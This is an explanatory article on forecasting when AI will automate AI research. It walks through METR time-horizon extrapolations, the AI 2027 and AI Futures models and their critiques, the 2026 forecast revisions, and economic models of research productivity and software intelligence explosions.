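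Combining lists is a weaker answer to the problem of memory, because all 15 were made by people living at about the same time, who knew far more about the last few centuries than about the Stone Age. Adding lists averages out the compilers' individual preferences but not a bias they all share. The lists were also not fully independent, because two were Modis's own and he had drawn on other people's.

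Modis also drew the opposite conclusion from such data, that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped one, which accelerates at first and later levels off, and judged that the S-shaped curve fitted better. The two curves are hard to tell apart before the turning point, which is also why the population curve seemed to fit so well in 1960.

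In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis calculated that the exponential curve required more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Few historians would say this happened, but the test is no more objective than the lists, because someone could count each famous mathematical problem solved in 2026 as a milestone or count them all as part of a single one, the arrival of capable AI. Measured quantities, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, are better data for testing whether AI progress is accelerating.

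## Which assumptions decide the date in AI 2027 and the models that followed?

Since 2025, forecasters have been able to extrapolate from measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete. The scenario *AI 2027* and several later models use these measurements to estimate when AI research will be automated. The estimates still rely on judgement, and one choice about the shape of the trend's curve can move the date by decades.

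### Measuring time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system usually succeeds at most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the system's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter. Both horizons measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works on it.

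The estimates have become less precise as AI has improved, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at recent rates.

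The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 the horizon at 50% reliability will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability on the same tasks.

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, the forecast needs one formula:

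wait = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table uses roughly the slowest and fastest of these. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about what the best systems had in early 2025, and counts 2,000 working hours a year.

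| Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 4.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 year of work | 13.0 | 7.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 9.5 years | 6.1 years |

The date depends on both the rate and the horizon needed. The faster rate may not last. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, suspects that it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. They cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up most of their training budget. AI Futures Project points out that the plain extrapolation also leaves out any slowdown in spending and any help that AI gives to its own development.

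### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

For the timelines forecast behind the scenario, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would exist. This is an AI as productive as a leading company's whole coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon such a coder would need.

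| Input | Central value |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 1.5 months for Jurkovic, 10 years for Lifland |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 |
| Shape of the curve | About 40% on constant doublings and 40% on doublings that each take 10% less time |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research by AI | 1.1 times at the start, rising as AI approaches the goal |

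The model then adds a few months for the coder to become cheap and fast enough. It applies AI's speed-up to improvements in algorithms but not to growth in computing, and averages the two rates. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast. Each day's progress slightly raises the next day's speed-up, so even runs with "constant" doublings accelerate.

The option that each doubling takes 10% less time has a much larger effect. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

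T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months in total. With a first doubling of 4 months and no speed-up from AI, the results are as follows.

| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Months if doublings stay constant | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.5 months of work | 40 | 26 |
| 15 | 4 years of work | 60 | 32 |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 80 | 35 |
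| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 40 |

This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like the one in the population curve, except that each doubling takes a tenth of the time left before it instead of about half. Raising the horizon needed from 4 years of work to 131 adds 20 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only about three if each is faster than the last. With shrinking doubling times, even a large error in the horizon needed therefore changes the date little.

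The date depends on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last, because the curve becomes infinite after a period equal to the first doubling time divided by that percentage. With the model's own values of 4.5 months and 10%, this takes 45 months. At 15% it would take 30 months, and at 5% it would take 90. Yet the first version of the model varied most other inputs but used exactly 10% in every run.

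The starting horizon matters as little as the horizon needed. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035 because the extra doublings cause a long delay in runs where the doubling time doesn't shrink. The most likely date therefore barely depends on what AI could do at the start.

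### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal, the writer who found the error in the expert panel's survey, is a computational physicist and published a long critique of the model in June 2025. It objected most strongly to the shrinking doublings, for which the forecasters had given little evidence.

One of their arguments was that longer tasks need few extra skills. They suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is between five and six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about one half, so this is consistent with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. But titotal doubted the premise, because an amateur can complete a week-long programming task by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs an experienced professional. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

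Another argument was that companies had begun to release their models sooner after training. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. The argument therefore supported the opposite conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

The data could not determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted about equally well. One curve became infinite by 2030, when the other gave a time horizon of a few months. titotal also sketched several futures that someone could defend using the same data.

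| Assumption about the horizon | Reaches 1.5 months of work | Reaches 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings and research speed-up, with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster doublings of 2024–2025 continue | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Progress accelerates gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

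METR's long-run trend of seven months per doubling, in the first row, has already proved too slow. It would have given an 80% horizon of one hour by spring 2026, about 14 months after the 15-minute starting point, but Anthropic's Mythos model had one of about three hours. A constant doubling time of four months gives 2.8 hours over the same period, and one that starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 2.9. The two curves are almost identical so far, but the one with the shrinking doubling time becomes infinite in late 2028, while the other does not reach ten years of work until the middle of 2030.

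titotal also ran the research speed-up backwards as a test. The model implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. To make the equation agree with that estimate, the speed-up at the superhuman coder would have to be just 1.17 times, which is hardly any.

The forecasters preferred their other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts when AI matches the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks, extends the time horizon for a while, and then adds separate guesses for the remaining obstacles. With central values, the horizon step adds about 18 months and the guesses add about 24. The written account described a curve fitted to the benchmark's scores, but titotal found that the code never used the curve and that each forecaster had entered a range of dates directly.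 Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges, and agreed to make this clearer.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but later changed this to say that it might. Lifland had already released a revised model that varied the 10% and moved the dates a year or two later, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

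The two sides disagreed most about what to do with a weak model. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered theirs the best available and challenged critics to build a better one. titotal declined and argued for plans that work across a wide range of dates. The lack of a better model is a reason to use this one with caution, but it does not make it more likely that each doubling will take less time than the last.

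### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all the coding staff of a leading AI company. Unlike the superhuman coder, it doesn't have to be extremely fast and cheap.

The model begins with METR's trend and a judgement about what time horizon an automated coder needs. It converts that horizon into the effective compute required, and projects when a company will have that much. The structure resembles that of biological anchors, except that the requirement comes from tests of AI instead of comparisons with the brain. The projection assumes that computing and staff will grow more slowly in future, and that progress will speed up as AI does more of the coding. The group runs the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation.

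AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The main inputs differ greatly in how much they rest on data.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing AI systems | METR's measurements |
| Current doubling time | Measurements, plus a judgement about which years are typical |
| Current speed-up from AI | Conflicting surveys and trials, plus judgement |
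| Future growth in computing and staff | Projection from past growth |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether successive doublings get easier or harder | Mostly judgement |

The new model's dates were about three to five years later than the old one's. With Lifland's median inputs, the old horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if each doubling took less time than the last, and September 2028 if every doubling took the same time. The new model gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference from the January 2027 date.

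| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Computing and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing for experiments as well as staff | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than expected. Nearly all the rest came from changes in how the modellers thought research works.

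The two-year item shows how this happened. The old model had an implicit assumption that if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the help continued. In the new model, improvements get harder to find, so the benefit fades. In Davidson's standard settings, for example, one lasting doubling of research effort eventually makes software about 2.4 times as efficient as it would have been, and adds nothing after that. The old model's speed-up from early AI systems was also too high, and a programming error caused about half of the excess.

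### Whether doublings get easier

The new model still needs an input for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that changing this input could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Kokotajlo ran a narrower test with his own December settings, which included a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required 80% horizon of three years. He changed only the curve.

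| Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Doublings get shorter | 2029 |
| Constant doublings | 2034 |
| Constant doublings of about 4 months | 2030 |

The full range is so wide because the date depends heavily on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. Suppose the horizon has to double 13 times and the first doubling takes 5.5 months. The 13 doublings would take 3.4 years if each is 10% shorter than the last, 6 years if they are constant and 11 years if each is 10% longer. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with only a few years of noisy measurements, as the Mythos result showed.

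Kokotajlo argues for the accelerating curve mainly on theoretical grounds. If AI will eventually be better than people at software tasks of every length, he argues, its horizon must eventually become infinite, but a horizon that doubles at fixed intervals always stays finite. Anyone who prefers constant doublings therefore needs to interpret the horizon differently.

The AI 2027 forecasters had themselves been unsure of this argument. METR measures how often an AI system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. A system that fails more often on longer tasks therefore has a finite horizon, even if it outperforms people at every length. This objection seems right about METR's measure. But an AI system could replace a company's coders while its measured horizon was still finite, so the objection leaves the date open and mainly shows that the horizon needed is poorly defined. Kokotajlo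 wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, or almost five years at 5.5 months per doubling.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa wanted a forecast that did not depend on time horizons at all. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, while his has eight, and it predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Two equations drive it. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency improves:

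improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing, S is software efficiency and f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. At 99% automation, each gets 100 times as much. But α is small, because adding labour without more computing brings limited benefit. If α is 0.2, the hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only 2.5-fold. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

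The second equation connects effective compute, which is C × S, to automation:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v is how readily better AI turns into more automation, and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. He estimates that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and the amount of computing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, the choice of v would have the following effect.

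| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to go from 50% to 99% automation | Time at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | About 490,000-fold | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | About 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

In the full model, the rate changes as AI helps with research and as spending slows after 2029. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v affect the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. The model still gives 2034 when β is 0.9, close to the top of β's range. The date falls after 2036 only when β is high and automation is slow. The relative importance of labour and computing hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly.

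Kwa made several choices that should delay the date. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, fast work on one task cannot make up for slow work on another, and the model does not use the time horizon. The model still gives a date in the early 2030s, so a forecast can reach that date without assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

It is weaker evidence that the date is right. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses, many of them borrowed from other timeline models. The model also has little history to be tested on, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. METR itself puts little weight on the exact year.

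### Adjusting the model by judgement

Forecasters can depart from their own model's results. With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032.

Lifland made most of the adjustment to allow for flaws he had not found in the model. The earlier benchmarks-and-gaps model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had chosen 2030 because he expected that model to have unknown flaws. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date, so he made a similar but smaller allowance for the new model, which the group had tested better. He also thought that a shortage of training data could slow progress more than the new model assumed. He moved the 90th-percentile date later too, from 2062 to 2085.

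Kokotajlo kept the model's median but put more probability on very early and very late dates. He felt that an automated coder could not be more than five years away, but he distrusted the feeling and mostly deferred to the model.

Allowing for unknown errors is sensible, but they could make a model's dates too early or too late. Lifland assumed that on balance they would make the dates too early, mainly because the known errors in one earlier model had mostly done so.

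### Updates in early 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Their model's dates were moving earlier by then. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and new models were still following the faster trend. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5.

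Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon needed from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change is purely a judgement, but it saves only about six months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. Cutting the doubling time by 1.5 months saves about 20 months if 13 doublings remain. Most of the shift therefore probably came from the measured trend, unlike the shift in December.

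### Speed-up and revenue instead of horizons

In August, the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers (which they call uplift) and how much revenue the leading AI company earns.

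Uplift became their preferred measure. If programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, u − 1 is the gain from AI, and the simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at a constant rate:

wait = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) / (u now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2 in August 2026, that the gain (u − 1) doubled every 5 months and that an automated coder corresponded to a u of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other values the group discussed.

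| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 times | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Current speed-up is 4 times | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current speed-up is 1.04 times | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The requirement now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, whereas the date used to vary by several years across the plausible range of required horizons. But some of the uncertainty now lies in the current speed-up, which is hard to measure. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and the estimate of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study. AI Futures Project thinks both are biased, because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and people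 who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in METR's study.

The doubling time has similar problems. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 1.25 the previous September, so the reported gain grew 12-fold in seven months, or one doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two surveys were not quite comparable, since the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a kind of average.

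Revenue is easier to measure, but it is harder to say how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. The forecasters expected this growth to slow, so they used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking and took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but the same few people, who already had views about the date, chose the inputs for every method. They said they had tried to choose them without looking at the results first, though Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model. Brendan Halstead, who was giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

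The August forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as technically possible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so some of the difference may come from a change in the question being answered.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast again. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

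From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system could replace all of a company's human researchers, so it is a harder goal than an automated coder.

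| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

For one of the new estimates, the group filtered the old model's simulated histories, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in these histories was February 2027. It was later when the histories also had to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May. Filtering follows the same logic as Davidson's reweighting, which gave less weight to assumptions that had predicted events badly. But if an observation had less than a 4% chance under a model, the model's structure may be wrong, and filtering cannot fix that. Simpler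 extrapolations of research skill, reported speed-up and the share of automated work gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

The forecast now depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, compared with about 1.3 if it accounts for 40%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra computing for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, which would reduce AI's share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

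Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the measurements behind the older forecasts. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests. Naam compares horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete, at 80% reliability. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon projected in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

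A 33-fold error in the starting point delays the date by only about 20 months, because it amounts to five doublings at 4 months each. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is more serious for these forecasts, because a longer doubling time delays every remaining step. If the horizon on real work doubles every 8 months instead of every 4, ten more doublings take nearly seven years instead of just over three. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but they measure real research more directly than METR's tests do.

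## How fast would research go if AI did it?

When AI takes over research, it adds research effort, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists have measured this growing difficulty in technologies that people developed without much help from AI, and modellers use those measurements to estimate whether automated research would keep getting faster.

### The falling productivity of research

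*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep the technology growing by the same percentage every year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. This gives less weight to weaker researchers, who earn less.

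Computer chips are their best-known case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by half every ten years. The version published in 2020 gives the same figure, but the figure depends on which spending counts as chip research. Other ways of counting the whole industry's spending put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold.

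| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

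Research productivity sometimes rises. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose slightly for cotton when they included research on crop protection. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial increased until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. Research in a young field can therefore become easier for a while, which may matter for AI.

Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that this method divides each year's growth by the same year's researchers, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years. This delay could distort the trend if research effort grew faster in some decades than in others. If effort grew at a steady rate, the delay alone would not create a false decline, because every year's figure would be off by the same factor.

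A second challenge comes from a study of 45 years of patents by US firms, in which the number of patents per unit of research spending rose. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the study. Bloom and colleagues count anything that raises productivity by a fixed percentage as one idea, and they concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A forecaster estimating when a technology will reach some level needs the growth figures, even if patents per unit of spending are rising.

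### When the technology does the research

Growth models turn these records into an equation:

growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles growth, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time the technology doubles.

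When a technology grows at a steady rate, rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so

λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

A forecaster can therefore get the ratio from the record without knowing either exponent, by counting how many times the technology doubled for each doubling of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, so the ratio for chips is about 5. For the US economy it is about 0.3, and for corn it is 0.14 or 0.22, depending on which research is counted. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy, but only because chip companies increased their research so quickly. Each improvement in chips made the next one harder to find, but by much less than in the other fields.

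Now suppose that AI does all the research and that an AI twice as good supplies twice the effort. S then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

This is the rule behind the population and output curves, with λ − β as the exponent b. Progress speeds up only if λ/β is above 1. The ratio was well above 1 for chips, but chip progress never sped itself up, because doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers.

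The table covers both sides of the threshold, assuming λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last when β is 0.8, and about 15% more when β is 1.2.

| Doublings | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20 | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Infinitely many | 46 months | Never | Never |

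A modest change in β therefore determines whether there is a mathematical singularity. The two estimates of β for corn, 4.5 and 7.2, are proportionally further apart than 0.8 and 1.2, even though they differ only in which research Bloom and colleagues counted.

The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but λ also affects how quickly it speeds up. With a ratio of 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if λ is 1, but only 7% less if λ is 0.5. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when effort doubles within a year than when it grows over decades. AI could multiply effort suddenly, so a ratio estimated from slow historical growth may be too high.

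### Estimating the ratio for AI software

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) applies a model of this kind to an AI company whose research is fully automated. It holds the company's computing power fixed, so all the progress in the model comes from better software.

They started their estimate of the ratio from image recognition, where software efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Using judgement, they then raised the ratio because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered it because the AI researchers in the model would not get more computing power for experiments every year, as human researchers had. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance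 that the ratio starts above 1.

They also estimated that software would improve 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI took over the research, with 8 in the middle of the range. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The initial jump in speed can matter as much as the ratio. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months with human researchers, and automation makes this eight times faster, so the next doubling takes about three weeks. If β is 1.2 and λ is 1, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. Efficiency still doubles almost nine times in the first year, which would have taken human researchers more than four years. If β is 0.8, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite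 in less than six months.

Software cannot improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden made the ratio fall as software approached a ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, they asked various people how much more efficient AI could become and had others review the guesses. One of them later conceded to a reader that the uncertainty was far wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The ceiling has little effect on whether progress speeds up at first, but it limits how far progress can go.

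### Research taste

The AI Futures Model also simulates what happens after AI has automated coding. Davidson and Houlden relied mainly on trends in software efficiency, while AI Futures Project focuses on research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

Better taste produces more progress from the same computing power. If a company can run 1,000 experiments a month and one in 100 leads to an improvement, it gets ten improvements a month. If researchers with better taste raise that rate to one in 20, it gets 50 without buying more chips. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company soon has more experiments ready than it can run.

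In the model, AI first replaces the company's coders and later matches the taste of its best researcher, which makes the human researchers unnecessary. Better AI then has better taste, which produces better AI. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even with fixed computing power. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It depends on the same comparison as the one between λ and β, except that the extra effort comes from better choices instead of more researchers.

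In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from matching the best human researcher to superintelligence within months, but in others, progress fades until the company gets more computing power. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and he raised this to 30%. He also raised the chance of getting there within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on this question than on when an automated coder would arrive.

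There is a little direct evidence on taste. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. That is fast improvement in a skill many people expected AI to acquire late. But the model requires an estimate of how much more progress a company gets from each experiment, and a score for single decisions doesn't convert into that number, because a researcher could make slightly better choices at every step and still be pursuing the wrong project.

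### Do experiments set the pace?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. This limit may be hard to see in the records because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power usually grew together. Suppose software doubled 1.4 times whenever both doubled, and both contributed equally. If only the number of researchers doubled, software would double 0.7 times, which puts the ratio below 1.

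Training time also limits how fast research can go. If training a new model from scratch takes three months, a company can produce only four generations a year, however fast its researchers think.

Eth and Davidson (2025) considered both limits in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and concluded that they might be avoidable. A company could improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or test ideas on smaller models. Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less computing. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments of a given kind. This helps least with experiments on the largest models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to make those models more capable, so the experiments still need as much computing as before.

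These replies make it plausible that labour can partly replace computing, but forecasters disagree about how much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if AI made every researcher work about five times as fast. It puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. Each figure implies an exponent relating labour to progress, and the last column uses that exponent to estimate how fast progress would be if researchers worked 100 times as fast.

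| Source | Speed-up of researchers that doubles AI progress | Progress if researchers are 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 7 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 5 times as fast |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 2.4 times as fast |

If Anthropic's figure is right, even an enormous increase in researchers' speed would raise the pace of AI progress only to about the low end of Davidson and Houlden's initial jump. Redwood Research considers the figure far too pessimistic. All three estimates are guesses about conditions no company has yet experienced.

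### Measuring AI's share of AI research

In 2026, AI companies began to publish measurements of automated research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it and how companies use their computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

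If AI automates 26% of tasks and people concentrate on the rest, as in Thomas Kwa's model from the previous section, each remaining task gets only about 1.35 times as much human labour. The share of tasks automated is not the same as the speed-up in research. Most of the speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks.

The increase since February was far faster than the models predicted. In Kwa's model, going from 1% to 26% of tasks takes about four years with the middle setting for the speed of automation and two years with the fastest. Anthropic's measure rose by the same amount in six months. Kwa's settings may be too slow, but the two percentages also measure different things. Kwa models the share of tasks that AI can do, while Anthropic measured the share that Claude led. Staff may have spent those months handing over work that Claude could already do, in which case the share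 rose faster than Claude's abilities.

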